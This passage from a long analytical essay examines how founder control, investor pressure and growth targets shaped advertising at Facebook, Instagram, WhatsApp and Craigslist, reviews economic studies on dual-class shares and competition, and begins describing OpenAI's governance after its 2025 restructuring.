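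Although Bosworth was the head of advertising, his memo has little to do with ads. He defended getting more people to communicate more often, and he joked about the idea that Facebook did this for its share price. The memo is good evidence that some executives had come to see growth as almost a moral duty, but it doesn't show that they felt the same way about ad load.

### Why a growth team should dislike ads

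Ads make people use a product less, so a team rewarded for the time people spend on it should oppose ads, and a company run entirely by such teams would show very few.

For some years Facebook behaved this way on phones. In December 2011 more than 425 million people used it on mobile devices, where it showed no ads, according to the prospectus quoted in MarTech's *Facebook Files To Go Public, The S-1 Is Live*. Facebook told investors that it needed mobile use to keep and attract users, but warned that mobile use could reduce the number of ads they saw.

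How much a growth team dislikes ads depends on the metric it is trying to raise. If ads cut a person's use from 60 minutes a day to 56, that person is still a monthly active user, so a team trying to raise monthly active users has little reason to object. A team responsible for time spent would notice the loss. By 2014 time spent had become one of Facebook's main metrics, according to New Public, yet the share of ads in the feed tripled over the next eight years. Teams that wanted more time spent cannot have driven that increase, so someone else must have wanted revenue enough to accept the loss of time.

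The growth team may still have contributed indirectly to heavier advertising. If a new user finds seven friends instead of two, the feed becomes more interesting and the user will put up with more ads before leaving. The growth team can then report more use and the ads team can sell more space, and at first neither has to give anything up. Managers can also more easily overlook how much the ads reduce use, because total use keeps rising.

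### Who changes the target

Facebook's bonus priorities already included revenue growth alongside user growth in 2011, before its stock-market listing. In July 2012, two months after the listing, Zuckerberg named "mobile, platform and social ads" as the company's priorities in its earnings announcement (Facebook, 2012). Facebook also began moving ads into the mobile feed that year. By 2014 the board committee was setting the bonus priorities in consultation with Zuckerberg and the finance chief, and Zuckerberg had enough votes to choose the board.

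Zuckerberg could change a measure even when this reduced use. He did so with the News Feed in 2018, and Facebook's teams then worked to raise a count of what the company called meaningful social interactions, such as comments between friends. According to documents reported by the Wall Street Journal, internal researchers later found that the change also rewarded angry posts, because these attract comments. The way teams and publishers pursued the new measure had effects that Zuckerberg had not announced and probably did not want.

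Zuckerberg may himself be the source of Facebook's growth culture. Noah Kagan, who worked at Facebook before Palihapitiya's team existed, recalled that Zuckerberg answered each proposal by asking "Does it help us grow?" and lost interest if the answer was no. The anecdote is second-hand, from Athabasca University's *Noah Kagan*, a blog post by a critic of Facebook. An employee told Levy that Facebook was "a try-it-and-iterate place, which is how Mark exists as a human", according to Michigan Public's (2020) review of Levy's book. If the culture did come from Zuckerberg, treating growth culture and the founder's choice as rival explanations counts some of his influence twice.

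Meta's executives, including Zuckerberg, tracked the average ad load and debated it, so it is hard to argue that this measure in particular rose through many small decisions without anyone choosing the total. Teams could find the least harmful ways to add ads, and their short tests could understate the harm, but the executives knew the total and could have reduced it.

Outsiders have tried to change what Meta rewards. In May 2026 a shareholder proposal asked Meta to report on whether it could link executives' pay to improvements in child safety, though Zuckerberg has enough votes to defeat any such proposal. Proxy Impact's *Report on the Feasibility of Linking Child Safety Improvements to Executive Compensation* (2026), written in support of the proposal, warned that lawsuits and regulation might force Meta to redesign features that increase engagement, which could hurt the company because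 it earns about 98 percent of its revenue from ads.

### When habits outlast the target

Defenders of the cultural explanation can reply that a new target doesn't replace the people, software and promotion habits that grew up around the old one. A manager who became senior by raising user numbers will probably hire and promote people with the same talent. If the chief executive later asks for well-being or safety, the teams know how to run a two-week test on clicks but have no comparable test for the new goal. The 2025 bonus decision fits this, since daily users still counted six years after they had dropped off the list.

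Facebook is a poor place to test this idea because Zuckerberg stayed as long as the growth team's leaders did. If the old habits survived, that may be because he wanted them to. Olivan's promotion offers a slightly better test. He became chief operating officer in August 2022 and took charge of the ad products while keeping the growth team. The share of ads in Facebook's feed was higher the following January, but the increase did not last. By January 2025, with Olivan still in the job, the share was slightly below its level before his promotion.

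Better evidence would come from a company whose leader changed the main measure while most of the staff stayed. If its teams kept winning approval for changes that raised the old number at the expense of the new one, their habits would be influencing decisions independently of the target. If those changes stopped within a few months, the culture would look more like a means of reaching whatever target the leader set. It would also help to study a company that kept its target but lost its experienced growth staff. If it then began rejecting changes it used to approve, the staff had mattered. Researchers would need records of rejected experiments as well as approved ones, and Facebook's public documents contain very few records of rejected experiments.

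## Craigslist, WhatsApp and Instagram: founders who resisted advertising

Three other companies show what can happen when founders who resist advertising keep control of their companies or sell them. Craig Newmark and his chief executive kept control of Craigslist, a website for classified listings. Kevin Systrom and Mike Krieger sold the photo app Instagram to Facebook, and Jan Koum and Brian Acton later sold it the messaging service WhatsApp.

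### Craigslist's few paid listings

Newmark started Craigslist in 1995 as an email list of events in San Francisco, and it became the most widely used classifieds site in the United States. A classified listing is itself a small advertisement, so Newmark showed restraint mainly by not charging for most listings. In *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, a dispute among Craigslist's owners, the Delaware judge William Chandler (2010) found that people could post almost everything for free and that the site sold no space to outside advertisers. All its revenue came from job listings in certain cities and apartment listings in New York.

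Those fees were enough to support Craigslist, which had about 34 employees working in an old house in a residential neighbourhood. A lawyer at eBay, by then a shareholder, saw Craigslist's budget for 2007 and forwarded it to a colleague with the comment "Look at all that cash!"

Craigslist still faced investor pressure. From 2002 Phillip Knowlton, one of its three shareholders, demanded that it charge for more of the site. Newmark and chief executive James Buckmaster resisted, and Knowlton threatened to sell his shares to a competitor. In 2004 he sold them to eBay. eBay paid $32 million, half to Knowlton and $8 million each to Newmark and Buckmaster, although neither of them sold any shares.

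Newmark then owned 42.6 percent of Craigslist, Buckmaster 29 percent and eBay 28.4 percent. Newmark had no majority of his own, but he and Buckmaster agreed to vote each other onto the board. eBay saw "tremendous untapped monetization potential" in the site and hoped to buy the rest of it. The two men ignored most of eBay's suggestions.

### How the dispute reached court

eBay's stake was just large enough to win one of the three board seats. Under Craigslist's system of cumulative voting, shareholders had one vote per share for each open seat and could give all their votes to one candidate. For every 100 shares in the company, eBay had 3 × 28.4 = 85.2 votes. Newmark and Buckmaster had 214.8, which comes to only 71.6 for each of three candidates, so they could not keep eBay's candidate out.

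In June 2007 eBay launched a rival classifieds site, Kijiji, in the United States. Its contract with Craigslist allowed this, but at the price of losing its veto over certain decisions, including the issue of new shares. Buckmaster asked eBay to give up its stake. Meg Whitman, eBay's chief executive, refused and offered to buy the rest of Craigslist instead. In January 2008 Newmark and Buckmaster adopted three measures, and told eBay only afterwards:

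- **A staggered board.** Shareholders would elect one director a year instead of three at once. With a single seat open, eBay could no longer concentrate its votes, and the majority would win every time.
- **A share offer.** Any shareholder who gave Craigslist the first right to buy their shares would receive one new share for every five. Newmark and Buckmaster accepted and eBay declined, which cut eBay's stake to 24.9 percent. Electing one of three directors took 25 percent.
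- **A poison pill.** If eBay bought even a sliver more of the company, or if anyone new acquired 15 percent, shareholders could buy new shares for almost nothing. Such plans normally exclude the buyer who sets them off, whose stake then shrinks. eBay could therefore sell its holding only in pieces.

eBay sued, arguing that the two men had breached their duties to a minority shareholder. Chandler let the staggered board stand, because Newmark and Buckmaster would have controlled the board with or without it. He cancelled the share offer, which they had approved as directors and accepted as shareholders.

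### Why the culture defence failed

Newmark and Buckmaster said they wanted the poison pill to protect a culture of public service after their deaths, when their heirs might sell to eBay and eBay might charge for much more of the site. They relied on an earlier case in which Delaware's courts had let the directors of Time Inc., the magazine publisher, defend its journalistic culture against a takeover. Voss (2010) noted in *The eBay Decision*, a law firm's commentary, that no Delaware court had previously considered whether a culture "divorced from any effort to promote shareholder value" could justify a poison pill.

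Directors who adopt a poison pill must show that they reasonably saw a threat to the company and responded in proportion to it. Chandler found that Newmark and Buckmaster had shown neither. They had not proved that Craigslist had a distinctive culture, since giving services away to attract business is an ordinary sales tactic, or that the culture benefited shareholders. He concluded that they had adopted the pill to punish eBay for competing. Even if the culture deserved protection, the pill did little to protect it, because the two men could preserve it themselves as long as they held the majority.

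He also rejected the defence as a matter of law. He admired their wish to serve communities, but they had chosen an ordinary for-profit company and accepted millions of dollars from eBay. Directors of such a company must promote its value for the shareholders, and "the 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that". Had the two men been the only shareholders, he wrote, nobody could have objected. (Since 2013 Delaware has also allowed public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns.)

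Part of this reasoning is open to question. Chandler himself described Craigslist as leading its market while hardly trying to make money, which sounds distinctive. He also outlined a commercial argument for free listings, which is that they attract the users whom employers and New York brokers pay to reach. Newmark and Buckmaster might have done better with that argument than with one about culture, but they made no serious attempt to prove it.

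Chandler cancelled two defensive measures but did not order Craigslist to run ads or raise its fees. Courts apply a much more lenient test to everyday decisions such as what to charge than to defensive measures, and they accept any rational judgment that a free service will benefit shareholders in the end. eBay got its 28.4 percent back but not its board seat, and in 2015 it sold the shares back to Craigslist. Craigslist's restraint has lasted but loosened a little as it has extended its fees, for instance by charging $5 from 2019 to list a privately owned car.

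### WhatsApp's promise

Koum and Acton worked at Yahoo for a combined 20 years, partly on its advertising systems, before launching WhatsApp in 2009. They charged users $1 a year after a free first year. Koum kept a note from Acton on his desk that read "No Ads! No Games! No Gimmicks!", according to Fortune (2025).

New users could follow a link to a 2012 post explaining Koum's opposition to ads, as Mother Jones' *WhatsApp, Bought by Facebook for $19 Billion, Promotes a Radical Anti-Corporate Message* (2014) recounts. Koum called ads ugly, insulting and distracting, but his main argument was that they take up engineers who could have improved the product. At every company that sells ads, he wrote in a passage quoted by Gruber (2025), many engineers spend their days collecting personal data and improving the software that mines it, to produce a slightly different banner. His argument adds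 to Brin and Page's worry in 1998 that ads would weaken a search company's incentive to improve its results.

Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014 for $19 billion. WhatsApp had 450 million users and about 50 employees, and had spent none of the money from its only investor, Sequoia Capital, according to TechCentral's *WhatsApp founders hated ads*. The price was about $42 per user, equal to 42 years of subscriptions at $1 a year if everybody paid, so Facebook must have expected another source of revenue or some other benefit, such as keeping WhatsApp away from rivals.

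Koum told users that nothing would change. In a post quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *WhatsApp founder says privacy policy will not change in Facebook era*, he wrote that he would not have agreed to the deal if it had meant changing WhatsApp's values. But in January 2016 WhatsApp dropped its subscription fee. Fortune (2016) reported that it had nearly a billion users by then, many of whom had no bank card to pay with. Dropping the fee made the service easier to join, but it also removed the founders' alternative to ads. That August WhatsApp began sharing user data with Facebook. Griffin (2016) pointed out in *WhatsApp data sharing with Facebook* that Koum's own post had explained what was wrong with this.

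### The founders' departures and the ads of 2025

Acton left in 2017 and told Forbes a year later that he had sold his users' privacy. He said Facebook wanted to put targeted ads in Status, WhatsApp's feature for photos and videos that disappear after a day. He had proposed charging heavy users a fraction of a cent per message instead, but Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, replied that this would not scale. The founders' contract entitled them to all their remaining shares at once if Facebook started monetizing WhatsApp without their consent. Facebook's lawyers argued that the company was only exploring monetization. Acton chose not to contest this and gave up about $850 million.

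Koum announced his departure in April 2018. He said he wanted time for interests such as collecting Porsches, while the Washington Post reported that he had clashed with Facebook over user data and encryption. The Wall Street Journal estimated that leaving early would cost him about $400 million in shares. His seat on Facebook's board had given him little power to overrule Mark Zuckerberg, who held most of the shareholder votes.

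WhatsApp's new management confirmed later in 2018 that ads would come to Status, but Facebook disbanded the team working on them, the Wall Street Journal reported in January 2020. Ads arrived in June 2025. A month earlier, Acton had testified in the FTC's case against Meta that WhatsApp was never meant to carry them, TechRepublic reported. Companies could buy ads in Status and pay to promote their channels, which are public feeds that users can follow. Both features are in a separate tab, and at launch Meta kept ads out of private chats. Meta said it would choose ads using information such as a person's country, language and followed channels, but not the content of messages. This excludes the most sensitive data but doesn't resolve Koum's complaint about how engineers spend their time.

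### Instagram's ad load

Systrom did not object to advertising in principle. Before Facebook bought Instagram for $1 billion in 2012, he had told investors that the app could earn money from ads. They wanted it to grow first, so they did not press him to start, according to the FTC's summary of his testimony. After Instagram introduced ads in 2013, Systrom approved them one by one, as the journalist Sarah Frier describes in *No Filter* (2020). Zuckerberg supported this cautious start, but having one person review every ad also kept the number of ads low.

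Facebook ended this approach in 2015, when it made Instagram raise its ad load quickly over Systrom's objections. Facebook was "under the gun" with "revenue pressure" at the time, according to the FTC's post-trial findings. It was not short of money, having made a profit of $3.7 billion that year, so the pressure more likely came from a revenue target or investors' expectations.

In 2018 Zuckerberg wanted Instagram to show more ads again. According to May's reporting, Adam Mosseri, who ran Instagram's product work under Systrom and soon succeeded him, told a colleague in August that Zuckerberg was "pushing hard" for this. The aims were to meet Wall Street's expectations and to bring Instagram's ad rules into line with Facebook's. Mosseri wrote that Instagram was already loosening its rules, but more slowly.

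Zuckerberg also wanted more ads on Instagram because he thought it was drawing people away from Facebook and that its lower ad load gave it an unfair advantage. The extra ads would slow Instagram's growth and let Facebook show slightly fewer. Zuckerberg considered this "a no brainer", while Systrom called it "a terrible tradeoff". Mosseri wrote that Zuckerberg wanted to "stick it to IG".

At the trial, Zuckerberg said he had mainly wanted Instagram to earn more. The company had been "lopsided", because Facebook brought in most of the revenue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Zuckerberg Defends Strategy Behind Instagram, WhatsApp Deals* (2025). The argument has some economic logic, because an owner of two similar apps earns more by spreading ads evenly between them. In the earlier model, an app showing *a* ads per hour eventually earns *a*(60 − 3*a*). If one app shows 14 ads per hour and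 the other 6, each earns 252, for a total of 504. If both show 10, they earn 600 in total from the same combined number of ads.

But Instagram was younger and still gaining users, so driving people away could cost it more future revenue than it would cost Facebook. The defence also doesn't explain why slower growth at Instagram counted as a benefit. In a May 2018 message, Zuckerberg wrote that the company should "immediately stop artificially growing Instagram in a way that undermines the Facebook network". He wanted to protect the service he had founded as well as raise revenue.

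In 2019, Instagram asked 230,000 users around the world about their complaints. The two most common were too many ads in Instagram and too many in its Stories. The survey came too late to inform the 2018 decision, and complaints don't show how many people used the app less. Time per person had stopped rising in mid-2018, at 36 minutes, and an internal analysis in 2019 attributed 40 percent of the decline that followed to TikTok. More ads may account for some of the rest.

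Systrom and Krieger resigned in September 2018. Ads were only a small part of Systrom's explanation in his testimony, according to May (2025), in *Instagram, Facebook founders’ rivalry spills into US FTC monopolization trial*. He complained mostly about staffing. In 2017 Instagram received none of 300 new positions for work on video, and when it passed one billion users it had about 1,000 employees to Facebook's 35,000. In July 2018 Zuckerberg also decided to remove the links to Instagram from the Facebook app. But Systrom agreed under cross-examination that Instagram had grown "incredibly fast" under Facebook and that Facebook had kept its promise of independence until 2018. That seems inconsistent with the forced increase in ads in 2015, unless the promise never covered revenue.

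Instagram kept growing after its founders left. Meta reported 2 billion daily users in July 2026 (Michigan Public, 2026), and forecasters expected the app to bring in about half of Meta's US advertising sales in 2025 (Bloomberg Tax, *Instagram’s Systrom Says Zuckerberg Saw App Growth as Threat*, 2025). Systrom was probably right that more ads made the app worse, but they did not stop its growth.

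### Keeping control and selling it

Craigslist's owners kept control over monetization because they kept their shares and could cover their costs without new investors. Knowlton and eBay could argue for more revenue but could not force it. The founders of WhatsApp and Instagram gave up that control when they sold. Afterwards they had promises, a contract clause and, in Koum's case, a board seat, but none of these let them overrule Zuckerberg.

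A small need for capital was not enough by itself to keep advertising out. WhatsApp had even more users per employee than Instagram did later, and it had not spent its investor's money. Instagram's investors were not pressing for revenue, and it had raised $50 million shortly before the sale. Neither company had to sell for lack of money. Their founders chose to accept very large offers from the owner of an advertising business, and that choice had more effect on advertising in the apps than anything they said later.

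The cases also complicate the test of what happens when a founder leaves, because Zuckerberg, the founder whose preferences counted in both, stayed. Facebook overruled Systrom on Instagram's ad load in 2015 and was doing so again before he resigned in September 2018, so his departure would not necessarily have caused a jump in ads. Both WhatsApp founders were gone by the end of 2018, yet users saw no ads for more than six years afterward.

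### Hand-picked cases and an 11-year delay

These three companies are a poor sample, so they cannot show how often a reluctant founder prevails. Craigslist is famous because it survived on few fees, while sites that turned down revenue and then closed are mostly forgotten. Facebook bought WhatsApp and Instagram because they were already succeeding, and we know about their founders' objections partly because lawyers needed the evidence. Craigslist does show that a popular free service can survive for decades without taking all the revenue it could. But it was unusually cheap to run, since its users wrote the listings and a few dozen people could operate the site. A company with high running costs, such as an AI developer, would find its example much harder to follow.

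The delay at WhatsApp is a stronger objection to the idea that selling control leads to ads, because the ads came 11 years after the sale. The founders' contract may explain the first four years, since it made introducing ads expensive while they stayed, but it cannot explain the years after 2018.

WhatsApp more likely stayed free of ads because Facebook could afford to wait. According to the FTC, WhatsApp lost money every year from 2015 until at least the first half of 2022, and Facebook covered the losses with revenue from ads on Facebook and Instagram. Meta said it had deliberately put growth before revenue, while the FTC argued that a large, free WhatsApp kept rivals out. On either account, Meta held back because waiting served its interests, and from the day of the sale WhatsApp's users depended on those interests to keep the app free of ads.

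## What studies find about share structure, market pressure and competition

The companies in the preceding sections are well known because they were unusually successful or ended up in court. Economists have studied stock-market pressure, founder control and competition in samples of hundreds or thousands of companies, where one unusual founder has less effect on the results. But they mostly measured investment, patents and share prices, and few of their results concern advertising.

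### Finance executives and earnings targets

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 finance executives, mostly in November 2003, for *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*. Seventy-eight percent said they would give up some economic value to keep earnings smooth. Many defended this as the lesser evil, because investors can overreact to a missed target.

One question asked what the company might do if, near the end of a quarter, it seemed likely to miss its earnings target. The table shows the percentage who agreed with each option. The last three columns divide the listed companies into groups. "Insiders" means executives and directors.

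| Possible response | Listed companies | Private companies | Technology companies | Insiders own few shares | Insiders own many shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut spending on research, advertising or maintenance | 79.9 | 86.4 | 90.0 | 78.5 | 80.2 |
| Delay a project, at a small loss of value | 55.3 | 59.1 | 71.8 | 51.5 | 58.0 |
| Offer customers incentives to buy more this quarter | 39.1 | 43.2 | 62.5 | 32.6 | 43.2 |
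| Change accounting assumptions | 7.9 | 13.6 | 12.8 | 5.9 | 8.6 |

Showing more ads is most like the third option, since it raises revenue now but may reduce it later. Technology companies were much more willing than others to choose that option, although they made up only about a seventh of the sample.

The survey's 46 private companies gave much the same answers as the listed ones, so managers can sacrifice value for a target without any pressure from the stock market. This fits Google's record, in which internal targets explained more than shareholders' demands did. Companies whose insiders owned many shares were no more patient than the rest. But insiders can own many shares without controlling the votes, and the survey had no questions about founders.

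Another question tested the effect of analysts' forecasts. Executives imagined a project that would return 16 percent when the company's capital cost 12 percent. On average, they put the chance of going ahead at 80 percent if the company would still meet the forecast, and at 59 percent if the project would make earnings miss it by 10 cents a share. In the second case, the average was 56 percent among executives whose companies gave investors a lot of earnings guidance and 64 percent among those whose companies gave little. Google's refusal to give guidance may therefore have helped its managers slightly, though by 2019 they were worrying about analysts' forecasts anyway.

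The main weakness is that the questions were hypothetical and only 10.4 percent of executives responded. Graham and colleagues note that executives may repeat what they learned in business school, and that the true figures could be higher because few people like to admit to destroying value.

### Listed and private companies

*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2014) used accounts from 2001 to 2011 to compare listed US companies with private ones matched by size and industry. On average, the private companies' yearly investment in fixed assets equaled 6.8 percent of their total assets, compared with 3.7 percent for the listed companies.

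Private companies also responded about four times as strongly as listed companies to new opportunities, which Asker and colleagues measured by sales growth. When sales growth rose by ten percentage points, private companies invested an extra 1.2 percent of their assets and listed companies an extra 0.3 percent.

Two further results suggest that the difference in responsiveness came from short-term pressure on listed companies rather than overspending by private owners. The difference was largest in industries where share prices react most to earnings news, and it disappeared where prices don't react. Companies that listed without raising new money, so that only their ownership changed, also invested less and responded less to opportunities after listing than before.

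The most important weakness is that the finding about responsiveness does not extend to companies as large as Alphabet and Meta. About 71 percent of the listed companies in the matched sample came from the smallest tenth of listed companies, and the largest tenth responded to opportunities even more strongly than the private companies did. The accounts also didn't show research spending separately. The evidence on listing is mixed, because Bharath, Dittmar and Sivadasan (2014) found that US manufacturers did not become more productive after they left the stock market.

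Asker and colleagues mention Baghai (2012), which found that listed food retailers under short-term pressure raised their prices relative to private competitors. This result is closer to advertising because ad load works like a price, so adding ads to reach a quarterly target is similar to raising prices. The temptation may be greater online, because shoppers see a higher price at once, while Pandora's listeners took more than a year to react fully to extra ads.

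### How voting control changes a company

*The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares* (Kim, Levit and Michaely, 2026) reports that more than 40 percent of the companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had dual-class shares. Supporters say this structure lets managers ignore short-term investors.

Jordan, Kim and Liu (2016), in *Growth opportunities, short-term market pressure, and dual-class share structure*, compared dual-class companies with similar companies with one vote per share. The dual-class companies had fewer short-term institutional investors, fewer analysts following them and a lower chance of being taken over. These market pressures increased when companies merged their share classes into one.

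Voting control may reduce share-price pressure a little in the average company, perhaps because impatient investors stay away. But Jordan and colleagues measured pressure by who owned and followed the shares, which doesn't show how managers behaved. Growth opportunities also declined after companies merged their share classes, so some of the change may have occurred because those companies were already slowing down.

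Voting control also makes it easier for insiders to misuse company money. In *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies*, Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009) studied 503 US dual-class companies from 1995 to 2003. Insiders held on average 66.8 percent of the votes but had a claim to only 39.4 percent of the profits. Where this gap was wider, chief executives were paid more, and acquisitions and large capital projects were worse for shareholders.

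Investors also value cash less when such companies hold it. Masulis and colleagues divided insiders' share of the votes by their share of the profits, and the median company had a ratio of about 1.7. Each increase of 1 in the ratio reduced the value of an extra dollar of cash by about 4 cents. Mark Zuckerberg's 61 percent of the votes and 13 percent of the shares give a ratio of 4.7, which would make an extra dollar at Meta worth about 11 cents less than at the median company. This comparison is rough because few companies in the sample had such a high ratio and the 4-cent estimate is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. The study compares dual-class companies mainly with each other, and those with high ratios may differ from the rest in other ways.

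These results match investors' complaints about Reality Labs, but they don't show whether controlling founders run more or fewer ads.

### Why the effect of control changes with age

Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2022), in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, measured the Tobin's q (roughly, market value divided by the book value of assets) of US companies that listed between 1980 and 2019. At the end of their listing year, dual-class companies had a q 14 percent higher than matched companies with one class of shares. The advantage then shrank, and after about seven to nine years their q was lower than that of the matched companies.

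The early advantage was greatest where a relatively young founder was still a senior manager. Only about 20 percent of dual-class companies merged their share classes within a decade, so most kept the structure after it had, on average, stopped helping shareholders. But Cremers and colleagues warn that companies choose their own share structure. Investors may let founders keep control because a company is already in great demand. In that case, its high valuation would fade whatever its voting rules.

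Kim and colleagues tried to address this problem by studying companies that changed their share structure. About 230 US companies adopted dual-class shares between 1971 and 2022, and about 350 gave them up. They compared the change in outcomes such as q at these companies with the change at companies that kept their structure. For example, if q rises from 1.50 to 1.75 at companies that switch and from 1.50 to 1.54 at the others, the estimated effect is 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21.

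In the study, q rose by 0.21 in the year companies adopted dual-class shares. The gain had essentially disappeared after ten years, though the companies continued to produce more patents. Investors seemed to expect this pattern. When companies aged 12 years or younger announced that they would adopt dual-class shares, their share prices rose by 2.9 percent on average. The response was 3.5 percentage points lower for older companies, whose prices fell slightly.

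Kim and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of the founder's incentives. Early on, the founder decides how much effort to put into the company, and this effort raises its earnings permanently. A founder whom shareholders can dismiss afterwards will put in less. But a founder who cannot be dismissed takes a growing share of earnings as private benefits, which include perks, pet projects that lose money and avoiding unpleasant decisions that would help shareholders. After *t* years the founder takes the share

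b = φ(1 − e^(−τt)),

where φ (phi) is the level that the share approaches over time and τ (tau) is how fast it gets there.

As an invented example, suppose φ is 20 percent, τ is 0.1 and the founder's extra effort raises earnings by 10 percent. After one year the founder takes about 2 percent, and shareholders receive 8 percent more than they would from a one-vote company. After about six years shareholders receive the same from either company. After ten years the founder takes about 13 percent, and shareholders receive 4 percent less than they would from a one-vote company.

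Companies that switched and companies that didn't had followed similar trends beforehand, which makes a real effect of voting control more plausible. But each company chose when to switch, possibly because its managers knew something about its future. Patents are also an imperfect measure of a founder's effort. Google and Facebook already had dual-class shares when they listed, so they are more like the companies Cremers and colleagues studied.

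### Whether founder control should expire

Founders of large companies often keep control long after these early years, and legal scholars disagree about whether they should.

Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani defended founder control in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016). They argue that a founder may see a way to make money that outsiders cannot check until it has worked. Shareholders who can vote the founder out may end the plan too early, even in good faith. Founders and investors can therefore both gain from an agreement that gives the founder secure control while the law protects investors from self-dealing. Larry Page made much the same argument to prospective Google shareholders in his 2004 letter.

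The argument assumes that the founder's vision will make the company more valuable and that outside shareholders will share the gain. It therefore supports a founder who limits ads because annoying users would lose the company money in the long run. It gives much less support to a founder who simply dislikes ads and expects the company to earn less forever, which is close to the position the Delaware court rejected in the Craigslist case.

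Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argued in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017) that founder control should end after a fixed term unless the other shareholders vote to extend it. In Cremers and colleagues' summary of their reasoning, the founder's special contribution fades as the company matures, while the founder usually sells shares and so bears less of the loss from bad decisions. Zuckerberg has 61 percent of Meta's votes but only 13 percent of its shares, so he bears $13 million of every $100 million that a project loses.

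Cremers and colleagues support such a vote and suggest holding it seven years after listing. Google's vote would have come in 2011 and Facebook's in May 2019. By press estimates, Facebook's outside shareholders voted heavily for one vote per share that month, so Zuckerberg would probably have lost his special voting rights.

A founder's defenders can reply that a fixed end date may fall in the middle of a long project, or lead the founder to hurry before it arrives. Kim and colleagues offer some evidence that end dates can do harm. When companies without a planned end date gave up dual-class shares, their valuation fell at first, while the valuation of companies with a planned end date hardly changed. Kim and colleagues think founders who expected to lose control had put in less effort from the start, so their companies had less to lose when that control ended. But founders who accept an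 end date may also have had less distinctive plans to begin with.

The case for a time limit on founder control is stronger if the aim is to protect shareholders than if it is to reduce advertising. Two studies with different methods found that the valuation gain disappears within about a decade. Neither side of the debate gives a reason to expect fewer ads after a founder loses control. Outside shareholders could then stop projects such as Reality Labs, but they would have little reason to cut profitable advertising.

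### Competition and the number of ads

In Anderson and Coate's model of broadcasting, competing channels carry fewer ads than a single owner would put on them. A monopoly may be better for society, because ads benefit advertisers and competition can push the number of ads too low.

The basic model leaves out the power over advertisers that a merger can give an owner. It assumes each viewer watches only one channel, so advertisers who want to reach everyone must buy time on every channel, whoever owns it. In practice a local advertiser can often choose between stations, so the owner of merged stations may want to sell fewer ads at a higher price.

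Przemysław Jeziorski examined both effects in *Effects of Mergers in Two-Sided Markets* (2014), using the wave of mergers among US radio stations from 1996 to 2006. He estimated how listeners choose stations and how advertisers respond to prices, then calculated how the mergers changed advertising. In small markets, where advertisers had few alternatives, merged owners tended to run fewer ads. In large markets they tended to run more, because they had little power over advertisers and some listeners annoyed by the ads would switch to another station they owned.

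Whether a station gains by cutting ads can depend on the size of its market. A hypothetical station sells ten minutes of ads an hour at $100 a minute and earns $1,000. In a small town, cutting one minute raises the price to $115, so the station earns $1,035 from the remaining nine. In a large city, advertisers can go elsewhere, so the price stays at $100 and the same cut reduces revenue to $900.

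Jeziorski's results depend on his model, because nobody can observe the same market in the same years without its mergers. Radio also differs from online services, since every listener to a station hears the same ads, while Meta adjusts the ad load for each person. But the economists in the FTC's case against Meta argued over the same two effects, and the radio results show that neither always outweighs the other. Google's power over the price of text ads likewise let it increase revenue without showing more of them.

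### Applying the results to advertising platforms

None of these studies measured ad load on a large online platform. The results on market pressure apply most directly. Managers told Graham and colleagues that they would give up long-term value to meet a target, and answers from private companies suggest this doesn't depend on being publicly listed. The evidence that listing itself makes companies short-sighted is weaker for very large companies.

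The results on founder control are harder to apply, partly because founders who keep control tend to run companies that investors are especially eager to buy into. Those companies may have products good enough to keep users despite many ads, so a simple comparison of ad loads at founder-controlled and other companies would not separate the effect of founder control from that of the product.

The valuation studies also group together very different uses of control. In Kim and colleagues' model, a founder who refuses profitable ads out of distaste is taking a private benefit, as is one who spends advertising revenue on an unprofitable headset. Both choices reduce the company's value to shareholders, but only refusing ads means users see fewer of them.

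A founder with a small stake and a majority of the votes bears little of the cost of either choice. Zuckerberg would bear only about 13 cents of each dollar of profit that Meta gave up by showing fewer ads. Craig Newmark, who had a larger stake in Craigslist, bore about 43 cents of each dollar it gave up, and he still kept most listings free. Zuckerberg had more secure control and would have borne less of the cost, yet the proportion of ads in Facebook's feed tripled.

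## OpenAI: advertising in a company controlled by a nonprofit

OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, began showing ads in February 2026, less than two years after its chief executive, Sam Altman, called advertising a last resort. Unlike Zuckerberg, Altman cannot outvote other shareholders. A nonprofit chooses the company's directors, so people with a charitable purpose formally control a company that needs enormous amounts of money.

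### Who controls OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise capital. Later investors wanted it to become a more ordinary company. The $6.6 billion OpenAI raised in late 2024 would have turned into debt if it had not restructured, according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, an article by a scholar of nonprofits. In October 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, approved another $22.5 billion on condition that OpenAI complete the restructuring, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. These investors could not appoint directors, but they could withhold money until OpenAI changed its structure.

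OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. The Foundation appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

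At the restructuring, the Foundation held 26 percent of the shares, Microsoft about 27 percent, and staff and other investors the remaining 47 percent. A share table that leaked in spring 2026 has almost the same figures for the Foundation and Microsoft, and lists SoftBank at 11.7 percent, Amazon at 4.7 percent and the chipmaker Nvidia at 3.5 percent. Altman had no shares, according to Celebrity Net Worth's *Leaked OpenAI Equity Spreadsheet Reveals Ashton Kutcher Invested $30 Million*. The leaked table is unconfirmed, and later funding will have changed the percentages somewhat. Even a large grant of ordinary shares would not give Altman founder control, because the Foundation holds the special class of shares that carries the right to appoint directors.

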